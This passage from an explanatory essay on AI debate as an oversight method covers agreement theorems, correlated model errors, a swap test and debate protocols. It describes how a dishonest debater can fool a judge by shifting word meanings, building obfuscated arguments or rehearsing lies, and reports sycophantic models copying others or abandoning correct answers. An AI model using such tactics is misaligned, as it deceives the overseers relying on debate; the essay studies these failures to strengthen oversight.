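The agents in the nine-world example also disagree at first, but they share a prior. Agent 2 might offer 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if the world is 3 or 4. In world 1, both agents would expect to profit, since agent 2 values the ticket at 50p and agent 1 values it at about 33p. But in world 9, agent 2 would know that the ticket was worthless, so the bet fails the test. No other list of payments can pass it. If each agent expected a profit in every one of its cells, both would have a positive average profit under the common prior. That is impossible because one agent's profit is the other's loss.

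The argument in the other direction is geometric. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, observes that an agent's possible priors are all the weighted averages of the beliefs it would have in its different cells. A common prior is a point in both agents' sets of possible priors. If the sets don't overlap, a flat surface can separate them, and its coefficients give the payments for a bet that both agents like. Feinberg (2000), in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, extends the result to infinitely many worlds under a compactness condition and shows by example that the condition is necessary.

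To apply the test to two AI systems, an experimenter would need a list of the possible worlds and each system's probabilities under each body of evidence it might have received, not just the one it did receive. These probabilities are easier to get from AI systems than from people, because an experimenter can give fresh copies of a model different logs. But a log with twenty yes-or-no entries has more than a million possible versions. The systems would also have to assign coherent probabilities and report them honestly, and some critics doubt that language models have the kind of beliefs the theorem requires.

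Even a successful test would show only that the priors differ, not which one is better. The difference might also be too small to matter. Hellman shows in *Almost Common Priors* that the closer two agents are to having a common prior, the less they can both expect to gain from a bet.

### How much communication agreement takes

Agents rarely need to agree exactly. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that two agents with a common prior can agree to within ε, with high probability, by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. If δ is the acceptable chance of failure, the number of messages is at most on the order of

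1 / (ε²δ)

The agents need on the order of 2,000 messages to agree to within 10 percentage points with a 5% chance of failure, and on the order of 200,000 to agree to within 1 point. These figures don't depend on how much the agents know, so they are the same for a log of ten lines and a log of ten million. Aaronson also gives a version for agents with limited computing power. Someone who inspected their knowledge and the transcript could not tell the agents from perfect Bayesians.

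The bound limits how much communication the agents need to reach agreement, but it doesn't guarantee that their shared estimate is accurate. The agents with the two coins agree after one exchange without learning anything. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the question of when the agreed estimate is approximately correct as open.

More recent work requires calibration instead of perfect Bayesian reasoning. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) proves agreement results for agents that meet calibration-like conditions. It makes no assumptions about the data distribution, and its algorithms always run in polynomial time. When the agents are Bayesians with a common prior, it recovers theorems like Aumann's. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) adds learning conditions under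 which agreement also combines what the agents know. These conditions must exclude cases like the two coins.

### Trying it with AI agents

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compare agents that exchange probabilities with agents that exchange only their preferred actions. In their theoretical model, Alice and Bob see different bits, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. With three bits, Alice sees b₁ and b₃ and Bob sees b₂. Given all three, the probability that "yes" is the correct action is

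0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average out to zero for her and she announces 0.70. Bob infers that b₁ is +1, uses his own bit and announces 0.55. Alice infers that b₂ is −1 and announces 0.45, which is the fully informed answer and favours "no". If they had exchanged only actions, they would have said "yes" all three times. In this example, exchanging only actions leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

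Exchanging probabilities works here because each bit changes the probability the speaker announces. The two-coin example fits the same formula with a weight of 0 on b₁ and 0.5 on b₁b₂, but these weights make Alice's first announcement uninformative. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring every weight to be positive.

The researchers then tested the idea on mazes six squares wide, with each agent seeing half the squares. Small models trained for the task solved more mazes over four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged actions. Of four general-purpose GPT models, only GPT-4.1-mini did better when stating probabilities than when stating actions, and only slightly. After the researchers corrected the stated probabilities using a separate set of mazes, the success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

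Part of that gain had little to do with pooling. The right move was down or right 97% of the time, and a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left did about as well as the correction for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5. Sharing more text doesn't necessarily help agents pool information either. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, agents that received the previous agent's full response solved almost no mazes, even though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of them when it could see the whole maze.

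Shi and colleagues also imitated sycophancy by pulling some of the small models' reports towards the previous speaker's number. When they combined this with miscalibrated confidence, performance collapsed over the rounds. A correction that used both the current and previous reports recovered nearly all of the loss. When two systems' numbers converge, they may be learning from each other, or one may be copying the other.

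Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior altogether. For two agents and one task with D possible states, the upper bound becomes

D + 1 / (ε²δ²)

up to a constant factor. Thirty yes-or-no facts make about a billion states, so the first term can be enormous, whereas Aaronson's bound doesn't depend on the number of states at all. Nayebi presents debate as a special case in which two agents must agree exactly. That is a loose fit, because debaters in the original proposal never have to agree and have opposing interests, while Nayebi's agents are trying to reach agreement.

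### Why debate cannot add evidence

Bayesian agents can't get more information out of a debate than their pooled evidence contains, however many messages they exchange. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Multi-agent decision making* from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell proved that garbling an observation, which means replacing it with a noisier or less detailed version, can never raise a Bayesian decision-maker's expected payoff, whatever the decision. Zhang and colleagues show that the outcome of a vote or debate is a garbling of the agents' private evidence. They acknowledge that the mathematics is old and that only its application to groups of AI agents is new.

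The result sets an upper bound. The agents in the nine-world example reach it, but the agents with the two coins fall far short. The bound holds regardless of the protocol's details, as long as the question has a fixed list of possible answers and the agents are Bayesian and start by considering each answer equally likely.

Since agents often can't share their private evidence, Zhang and colleagues estimate the pooled answer by multiplying the agents' probabilities for each option and rescaling them to add up to 1. If two agents each give "yes" a probability of 2/3, the estimate is 80%. This is exact if the agents' evidence is independent given the true answer. If both have read the same log, the estimate counts it twice, and the right figure is still 2/3. The method also fails for the two coins, where it gives 1/2. The tosses are independent, but if the coins are known to match, seeing one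 reveals the other. Zhang and colleagues report that their method beat the voting and debate methods they compared it with on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

The ceiling set by the debaters' pooled evidence doesn't limit what a judge can gain from their reasoning. Bayesian agents have already drawn every conclusion that their evidence supports, so another agent's argument can help them only by revealing something that agent has seen. Real judges haven't done all that reasoning, so an argument can help them even if it reveals no new evidence. In the prime-number game that Irving and colleagues describe, neither debater needs private evidence, and the debate still helps the judge find an error that the judge could never have found by counting. A judge who opens the backup folder partway through a debate can also go beyond the pooled evidence, because the folder may contain something that neither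 debater has seen.

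## Disagreement that does not come from evidence

Under Aumann's conditions, two agents can assign different probabilities only if they have seen different evidence. But two language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and so can one model that answers it twice. Konigsberg calls this pseudo-disagreement and argues that it is not a sign of unshared evidence. If so, two systems that disagree may have seen the same evidence, and asking what each has seen may not help a judge explain their disagreement.

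### Konigsberg's argument

Konigsberg treats a language model as a function f that turns an input x into a probability distribution over possible outputs. Two models pseudo-disagree about x if

f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)

Disagreement that does not come from evidence can arise between models whose distributions differ, or between models that produced different samples from similar distributions. A single model pseudo-disagrees with itself when two samples from its distribution f(x) differ. Konigsberg considers this the clearest case, because nothing about the world differs between the two samples.

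The argument depends on distinguishing informational divergence, where agents have different evidence about the world, from functional divergence, where they turn the same input into different outputs. Aumann's theorem covers only informational divergence. Konigsberg says that if two models answer differently because of their training, they haven't observed different things about the question. Someone who learns that they disagree therefore learns only about the models, not about the world.

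Konigsberg also argues that the theorem doesn't apply to language models because they have no beliefs. Beliefs are about the world, whereas a model's probabilities are about strings of text. A model may write that there is a 70% chance of rain only because that sentence is a likely continuation of the prompt. On this view, a model that changes its answer during a debate is responding to a longer input rather than revising a belief.

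Divergent outputs are still useful on this view, because drawing more samples raises the chance that one contains the right answer, and widely scattered answers can indicate that a question is hard or ambiguous.

The paper appears not to have been peer-reviewed. Konigsberg's CV lists it as a preprint from April 2026, separately from the peer-reviewed articles, and the draft has a note that all its citations still need checking. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a format for auditing AI agents' reasoning, makes the more limited claim that applying Aumann's theorem to debates between language models is a modelling assumption, since agents built on one base model only approximate a common prior.

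### When a different answer is evidence

The definition of pseudo-disagreement requires both models to have the same input, so it doesn't cover the backup question, where A and B have different records. Konigsberg would deny that either system has evidence in the relevant sense. But A's prompt contains information about the backup that B's lacks, and giving B that information could change its answer.

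Models given identical prompts may still have learned different facts in training. Suppose a software company announced in June that its backup program would use a new folder. A model whose training data ends in May would place the file in the old folder, while a model whose data runs to September may have data on the change. If they answer the same prompt differently for this reason, they pseudo-disagree by Konigsberg's definition, yet stating the fact that one of them lacks could end the dispute. Konigsberg assigns such differences to the function rather than the observations, but the announcement would count as evidence if someone pasted it into the prompt. It's hard to see why it should not count as evidence when it was in the training data instead.

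In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models, the strong model gained more on tasks where the two were less alike, which the researchers attribute to complementary knowledge. This result also suggests that differences between models carry some information about the world.

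A model's answer can also be evidence even if the model has no belief about the question. Konigsberg compares models' internal representations of truth to a thermometer, which tracks the temperature without believing that it is cold. But people look at thermometers because the reading is evidence. Suppose yes and no are equally likely, model M is right 80% of the time, model N is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. After M answers yes, the probability of yes is 80%. If N then answers no, the odds of yes fall from 4:1 to 12:7, and the probability drops to 63%. A judge who ignored N's answer because N had no private evidence would be overconfident.

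Konigsberg's argument works better for repeated samples from one model. If we already know that the model answers yes 70% of the time, we learn nothing from one more sample. Otherwise, we can use samples to estimate how often it answers yes, and that rate is itself evidence if the model tends to be right more often when its samples agree.

Whether models have beliefs is harder to test. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined agents that gave up their answer when a unanimous majority contradicted them. In three of four models, a technique for reading the activations still found the premise behind the original answer. This supports Konigsberg's point that a model's output need not match its internal state. It also means that a judge who heard the agents agree could overestimate how much they agreed internally. But the technique found the premise behind the majority's answer too, so it doesn't show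 which premise the model accepted, if either. Adding the original premise to the activations restored the original answer only in the Qwen models.

The argument identifies a kind of disagreement that exchanging records can't settle. If two models have the same prompt and learned the same relevant facts in training, they have no more information to share. If they also understand the question the same way and keep their answers, their disagreement is a real contradiction.

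### Does discussion help on average?

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied multi-agent debate, a cooperative procedure in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The most common final answer wins. Unlike debate oversight, it has no judge, and no agent has to defend a side.

In their mathematical model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer. It picks an answer at random, with each answer's chance equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents it saw give that answer, including itself.

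Suppose five agents choose between two answers, and each has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers in a round are right, which would change every agent's weights to 6 and 4 and leave its belief in the right answer at 60%. If all five are right, that belief rises to 80%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 30%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the rises and falls cancel. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value.

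The proof requires the agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it observes. If the agent in the example observed five agents whose beliefs averaged 80%, its belief would rise from 60% to 70% on average. But Choi and colleagues show that a measure of the whole group's belief remains a martingale even when the agents differ.

Voting improves accuracy even if discussion doesn't. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for five copies of a small model, with the best of nine ways of organising the discussion.

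| Model | One agent | Vote without discussion | Best discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Discussion did sometimes beat voting. When the researchers gave the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, discussion reached 84% on medical questions, against 82% for a vote. They also tried preventing agents from changing an answer once it was correct. With five rounds of discussion, this raised Qwen's average from about 71% to 83%. Nobody could use this method in practice because it needs an answer key, but the gain shows how much accuracy the agents lost by abandoning correct answers.

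The theorem has little bearing on pooling evidence, because agents in the model count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If A told B that the backup had gone to a new folder, B would just count another vote for yes.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the model with what they call private critique, the extra weight an agent assigns after it has examined the others' reasoning. Let p be the agent's current belief in the right answer, m the total weight that its critique adds, and b the part of m that it expects to put on the right answer. The critique has an advantage of

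δ = b − mp

and the agent's belief in the right answer changes on average by

δ / (S + C)

where S is the agent's total weight before the round and C is the weight it adds during the round. Say that the critique in the five-agent example adds a weight of 2. Then S is 5 and C is 7, with 5 coming from the observed answers and 2 from the critique. If 1.8 of the critique's weight goes to the right answer, δ is 0.6 and the belief rises from 60% to 65%. If only 0.6 goes there, because a bad argument was persuasive, the belief falls to 55%. Discussion therefore helps if the agents can recognise good arguments, and does harm if bad arguments tend to convince them.

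Even good critique has diminishing returns, because S grows with every round and the same advantage then moves the belief less. Agents that have read the same discussion also tend to give more similar answers, which makes a vote less useful. According to Liu and colleagues, N agents whose answers have correlation ρ are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two.

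Liu and colleagues also trained models to choose between conflicting solutions, and report that these models did better when discussing math problems. The training improved the models' answers even without discussion, so better critique may not explain the whole gain.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the martingale result with a 2025 theory by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat voting if at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative. Yoa and colleagues conclude that discussion helps when something breaks the symmetry between the agents, so in their system a lead agent consults others only when the lead is uncertain. A debater gap could also break the symmetry if one agent has read the only log that settles the question and the others can recognise the log's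 value.

### Agreement that comes from shared errors

Models can also give the same answer for reasons unrelated to evidence. If two models learned the same misconception in training, a judge may mistake their shared error for independent confirmation.

To measure this, researchers have to allow for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore propose a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

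κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is what that probability would be if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 0 would mean they agree no more often than independent models would.

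Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong options at random.

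*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. With 15 models, some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but a judge who always dismissed the minority would have rejected many of them.

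Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers. The test had only 46 questions, too few for a firm conclusion, and a few of the shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key.

Shared errors also mislead programs that estimate each source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) points out that such a program can rank a group of agents as the most reliable when they are all making the same mistake. The proposed remedy is to give a single vote to each group of agents that share a base model or agree far more often than chance would predict.

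Similarity can affect the judge as well. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84, and a weaker correlation remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two. The experiment didn't involve debates, but a judge model might likewise favour a debater that resembles it.

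### The swap test

To find out whether two systems disagree because of their evidence, an experimenter can give each system the other's evidence. Suppose model M reads log 1 and gives yes a probability of 0.90, while model N reads log 2 and gives yes 0.20. The gap of 0.70 could come from either the logs or the models. The experimenter gives log 2 to a fresh copy of M and log 1 to a fresh copy of N. The table shows two possible results.

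| Result | M, log 1 | M, log 2 | N, log 1 | N, log 2 | Gap due to evidence | Gap due to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers follow the evidence | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Answers follow the model | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

In the first result, changing the log changes either model's answer by 0.65, while switching models on the same log changes it by only 0.05. In the second result, the two figures are reversed.

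Real results are rarely so tidy, because one model may respond to the logs more than the other does. The experimenter can then average each effect. If M₁ is M's probability with log 1, and so on, the two parts of the gap are

evidence: ½[(M₁ − M₂) + (N₁ − N₂)]

model: ½[(M₁ − N₁) + (M₂ − N₂)]

and they always add up to M₁ − N₂, the original gap. The averages can hide something important. If N answers 0.20 with either log while M moves from 0.90 to 0.25, the evidence accounts for 0.325 of the gap and the model for 0.375. This looks like an even mixture, but the individual figures show that M follows the logs and N ignores the difference between them.

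The next step is to give both models both logs. If M then outputs 0.88 and N outputs 0.84, nearly all of the disagreement has gone, so it came from differing information. If M outputs 0.80 and N outputs 0.30, a gap of 0.50 remains even though they have the same information. The experimenter would then have to check whether the models interpret the question differently or draw different conclusions from the logs.

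This step can uncover a disagreement that the swap misses. In version 3 of the backup question, where the log and the listing conflict, both models may answer yes when they see only the log and no when they see only the listing. The swap would then make the whole gap look like a difference in evidence. But if M trusts logs more than listings and N does the opposite, they will still disagree when each sees both the log and the listing.

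The experimenter also has to run each combination of model and log many times. If M answers yes to log 1 in 90% of runs, two runs will give different answers 18% of the time, although the model and the log are the same. This is Konigsberg's case of a model disagreeing with itself, and an experimenter who ran each combination only once could easily mistake it for an effect of the log or the model.

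The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. With ten runs per combination, the difference between M's 0.90 and 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.17, so an effect of 0.65 would be easy to detect. The difference between M's 0.90 and N's 0.85 is much harder to detect. Even with 100 runs each, its standard error is nearly 0.05, about as large as the difference. With 1,000 runs each, it falls to about 0.015. If the models state probabilities instead of answering yes or no, the experimenter still needs repeated runs, because the stated probabilities can vary too.

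Several studies use parts of this design. The harness study described earlier keeps the model fixed and changes the software around it. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tests several agents on tasks framed to either suit or oppose each agent's priors, which the researchers first measured by having the agent compare pairs of propositions. The agents' conclusions differed with the framing, in line with their priors, and the largest difference was in a medical task. This suggests that what Konigsberg calls functional divergence can behave much like a difference in priors, but the study didn't swap evidence between agents.

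To handle repeated samples, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes five answers from each of two models and compares all 25 pairs. Because some wrong options attract nearly every model, it also checks how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. A swap test needs similar care, because two models that give the same answer to both logs may share a misconception.

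An experimenter should run the test before assigning sides, so as not to blame the models for a disagreement that the instructions created.

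## How debate rules expose contradictions

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that Bali is impossible because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

Suppose the trip is four weeks away and the ordinary passport service takes six. Bob's reply refutes Alice's claim that no passport can arrive in time, and so removes her reason for ruling out Bali. Her premises are still true, because the traveller needs a passport and the ordinary service is too slow. The reply also doesn't show that Bali is better than Alaska. If the trip were only ten days away, the reply wouldn't refute even the claim that no passport can arrive in time.

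The exchange turns a vague disagreement about holidays into a precise one about delivery times, which somebody can check. It doesn't show why Alice raised the objection, because the transcript would be the same whether or not she already knew about expedited passports. If she didn't know, the debaters disagreed because they had different information, and she should now withdraw the objection. If she knew and hoped that Bob wouldn't mention them, she was misleading the judge.

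By this point the judge may have preferred Bali for its warmth, then Alaska, then Bali again. Irving and colleagues therefore end a debate when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels sure. They consider the method to have failed if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end. An experimenter can test for this by asking the judge's opinion during the debate.

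If Alice switches her recommendation from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate short, since nobody has to compare beaches or discuss the weather in February. But the judge is then trusting each debater to have picked the best reply available, and a debater can't pick a reply that depends on a fact it doesn't know.

### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

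In a recursive debate, each round focuses on one part of the previous round's argument. The prime-counting game described earlier works this way, and so does a dispute about any process in which each state follows from the last. For example, suppose an account starts at zero and has 1,024 transactions. Alice says the final balance is £5,000, but it is actually £4,900.

1. Alice states the balance after transaction 512.
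2. Bob compares her figure with the true one. If hers is wrong, there is an error in the first half of the ledger. If it is right, the error is in the second half.
3. They repeat this with the half that contains the error. After ten rounds, only one transaction is left.
4. The judge looks up that transaction, adds it to the balance before it, which both debaters accept, and compares the result with Alice's figure.

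The judge does one sum instead of 1,024. Bob's task is harder because he needs to know the true balance at every midpoint. If his copy of the ledger lacks transactions 300 to 400, he can't tell whether Alice's figure for transaction 512 is right. He would have to guess, and if he picks a half in which every step is correct, Alice wins. An honest Alice needs the whole ledger too. If she knows the final balance from a bank statement but has to guess the midpoint, she can lose even though her answer is right. The judge needs access to the disputed transaction to tell which debater is right in the last round.

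Irving and colleagues express the power of this method in terms of complexity theory. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In a debate about question q, Alice can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

This means Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ from Bob, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H accepts. With a polynomial number of turns, optimal play gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge working alone can answer only questions in the smaller class P.

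The formula covers every reply Bob could make, so the theorem assumes he will find a refutation whenever one exists. That is a demanding assumption even when he has all the evidence.

Narrowing also fails when no single step contains the error. Suppose Alice claims that a fair coin came up heads 1,000 times in a row. Each toss is plausible, so a judge who examines only one will find nothing wrong. Irving and colleagues leave open how to design a natural protocol for such random processes.

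In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues turned recursive debate into rules people could follow when arguing about physics puzzles. In each round, each debater supports a position with two to four claims and may object to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

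The debate rules tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so any claim that both accept can count as true. This is risky when one debater has information the other lacks. If system B honestly concedes a point about a scheduler log it has never seen, the judge will treat that concession as confirmation.

### Cross-examination and shifting meanings

Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters could avoid refutation in a recursive debate by changing what their words meant. Suppose Alice argues that X is true and that X implies Y. On one reading, X is true but doesn't imply Y, and on a second, X implies Y but is false. Alice adopts the first reading if Bob says that X is false, and the second if he says that Y doesn't follow.

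In another of their examples about prime numbers, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, and that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" includes 5, then two primes do lie between 5 and 10, but adding them to the three primes up to 5 counts 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, only 7 lies in the range.

Bob could settle that case by asking what "between" means. The physics debates were harder because a phrase such as "the displacement due to the iceberg" might mean a volume or a weight, and might cover the ice alone or the ice and the air trapped in it. Each debater had only 250 characters per argument, too few to rule out every alternative.

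Cross-examination is meant to stop Alice from changing the meaning of an ambiguous claim to escape an attack. The experimenter saves a copy of Alice as she was when she made the claim, and Bob can question that copy later. The copy must not see the turns after the claim, because if it knew which part of the argument Bob went on to attack, it could choose whichever meaning protected that part. If the copy always gives the same answer, Bob can attack the part of the argument that is false on that reading. If its answers vary, he can quote two conflicting ones to the judge.

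The rules let Bob ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to quote. Language models' answers vary at random, so an honest model that gives the same answer 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of giving at least one different answer in ten tries. Bob could present that answer as proof of dishonesty, so the judge should see all ten answers.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Alice's argument might depend on a computation state too large to fit in the transcript. In an ordinary debate, she could describe it vaguely and adjust the details later. With cross-examination, Bob can ask her earlier self for any detail, so she is in effect committed to all of them from the start.

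The proof relies on the debaters being copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows. Bob can then predict what Alice's earlier self will say and plan his attack around it. He can't do this if her answers depend on records he has never seen. When Barnes and colleagues adapted the method for people, who can't be copied, they had players go back and replay the debate if an answer surprised the opponent. They also relied on the players to talk in good faith until each knew nearly everything the other knew. The players had to close this debater gap before the method could work.

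In the backup question, the judge can use the answers of two honest copies to tell whether the records conflict, since the copies name different folders in version 1 and the same folder in version 3. But neither system has contradicted itself, and in version 3 the judge won't be able to find out which record is faulty by asking more questions.

Cross-examination may still catch a dishonest A in version 3. A would name a folder that B's listing doesn't cover, but a copy of A saved before B described the listing has no information about which folder to avoid, so it may name a different one. If A prepared its lie in advance, though, the copy can repeat it.

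Barnes and colleagues explicitly excluded some disputes over evidence. They dropped a question about how a slinky behaves because videos showed what happened but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation. They didn't expect or require debate to work if a debater could offer only empirical evidence. The backup question is this kind of dispute, because B can't work out what is in A's log by reasoning.

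### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

As Buhl and colleagues note, the PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters can have all the same evidence and still fail to find an error. Barnes ran into this in a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was playing both sides, so there was no debater gap. She was fairly sure the dishonest side's argument was wrong, because without friction its conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the faulty step.

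Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this problem an "obfuscated argument". Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. One of their examples is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. An honest debater shows that it isn't prime by running a primality test and proving that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater replies that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but a debater who could tell which one for every X could find the factors, and factoring is far harder than testing whether a number is prime.

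If Bob can't tell which half of an argument contains the error, he can only guess. If the argument has 1,024 steps, one of them false, and he picks a half at random in every round, his chance of ending at the false step is 1 in 1,024. If he could tell which half contained the error, he would reach it every time.

The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones may be just as long and also depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can then insist that an honest argument has a mistake somewhere. If a judge checks 50 random steps of a 1,000-step argument with one flaw, there is a 95% chance that all 50 are correct, as they would be in a flawless argument. Barnes and Christiano think that a judge might see through the RSA example, since the honest proof is so much simpler. But as far as they could tell, for every physics question they had been studying, a debater could construct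 an obfuscated argument indistinguishable from an honest one.

Writing out the whole argument for the judge may not be feasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation may be short in a form an AI system can check but far too long for the system to produce in a form a person can check.

A judge might mistake an obfuscated argument for a debater gap, because in both cases Bob may say that something is wrong but that he can't tell where. If Bob lacks a record, giving it to him could solve the problem, but more evidence may not help if he already has every record and can't search the argument. A version of the swap test could distinguish the two cases by giving a fresh copy of Bob everything Alice has seen and checking whether it can then locate the error.

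### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to pick out the false one.

Suppose there are 100 sub-claims, exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can give each one a 99% probability of being true. Alice can't exploit these estimates by pointing to one that should be higher or lower, because she can't identify the false claim either. Computer scientists call such claims computationally indistinguishable, meaning that they differ but no feasible calculation can tell them apart. In the paper's simplified model with q sub-claims, if Alice obfuscates again in the next round, Bob's probability will be off by at most 1/q², or 0.01 percentage points for 100 sub-claims.

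Accurate estimates for the sub-claims don't always settle the main claim. Alice's conclusion might need 100 sub-claims to all be true, each with a probability of 99%. If exactly one is always false, but which one varies, her conclusion is certainly false. If they are all true together 99% of the time and all false together otherwise, her conclusion is 99% likely.

The protocol therefore needs a stability condition requiring that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims not change the answer much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can meet this condition. Alice's claim is true if most of the published papers in some field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she cites 66 as support. For her to be wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 must fail. If each has a 99% chance of holding up, the expected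 number of failures is 0.66, so the chance of 17 or more is at most 0.66/17, or about 4%, even if the failures are correlated.

If an argument is unstable, the protocol returns no answer. Buhl and colleagues consider this safe, since giving no answer is better than giving a false one, but they add that the protocol isn't much use if this happens often.

Li and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the guarantee. It holds on average over a distribution of questions, so even well-trained debaters may be dishonest on a small fraction of them. It also ensures only that Bob has some winning reply to each dishonest strategy. That reply may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, and Bob would have to learn it in training.

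### Sensitive debate

Li and colleagues instead propose a protocol that covers the same class of stable problems without probability estimates. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and answers each one. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, he draws one sub-claim at random for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the last claim directly.

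If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her but most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of picking a false one. If she says that exactly 50 papers support her, one false claim is enough to overturn the majority, so his chance could be as low as 1 in 50. The protocol lets him reject that argument as too sensitive.

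To measure sensitivity for any kind of argument, Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total that meets this condition:

min(t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q)

With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 for each is enough, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. An argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims has a sensitivity of 100. This quantity is called fractional block sensitivity.

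Bob draws each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers must form a set that would reverse it, and that set has a weight of at least 1. If the protocol allows a sensitivity of at most ρ, Bob therefore has at least a 1 in ρ chance of drawing a wrong answer. Over d rounds, the chance of catching Alice is at least

1 / ρᵈ

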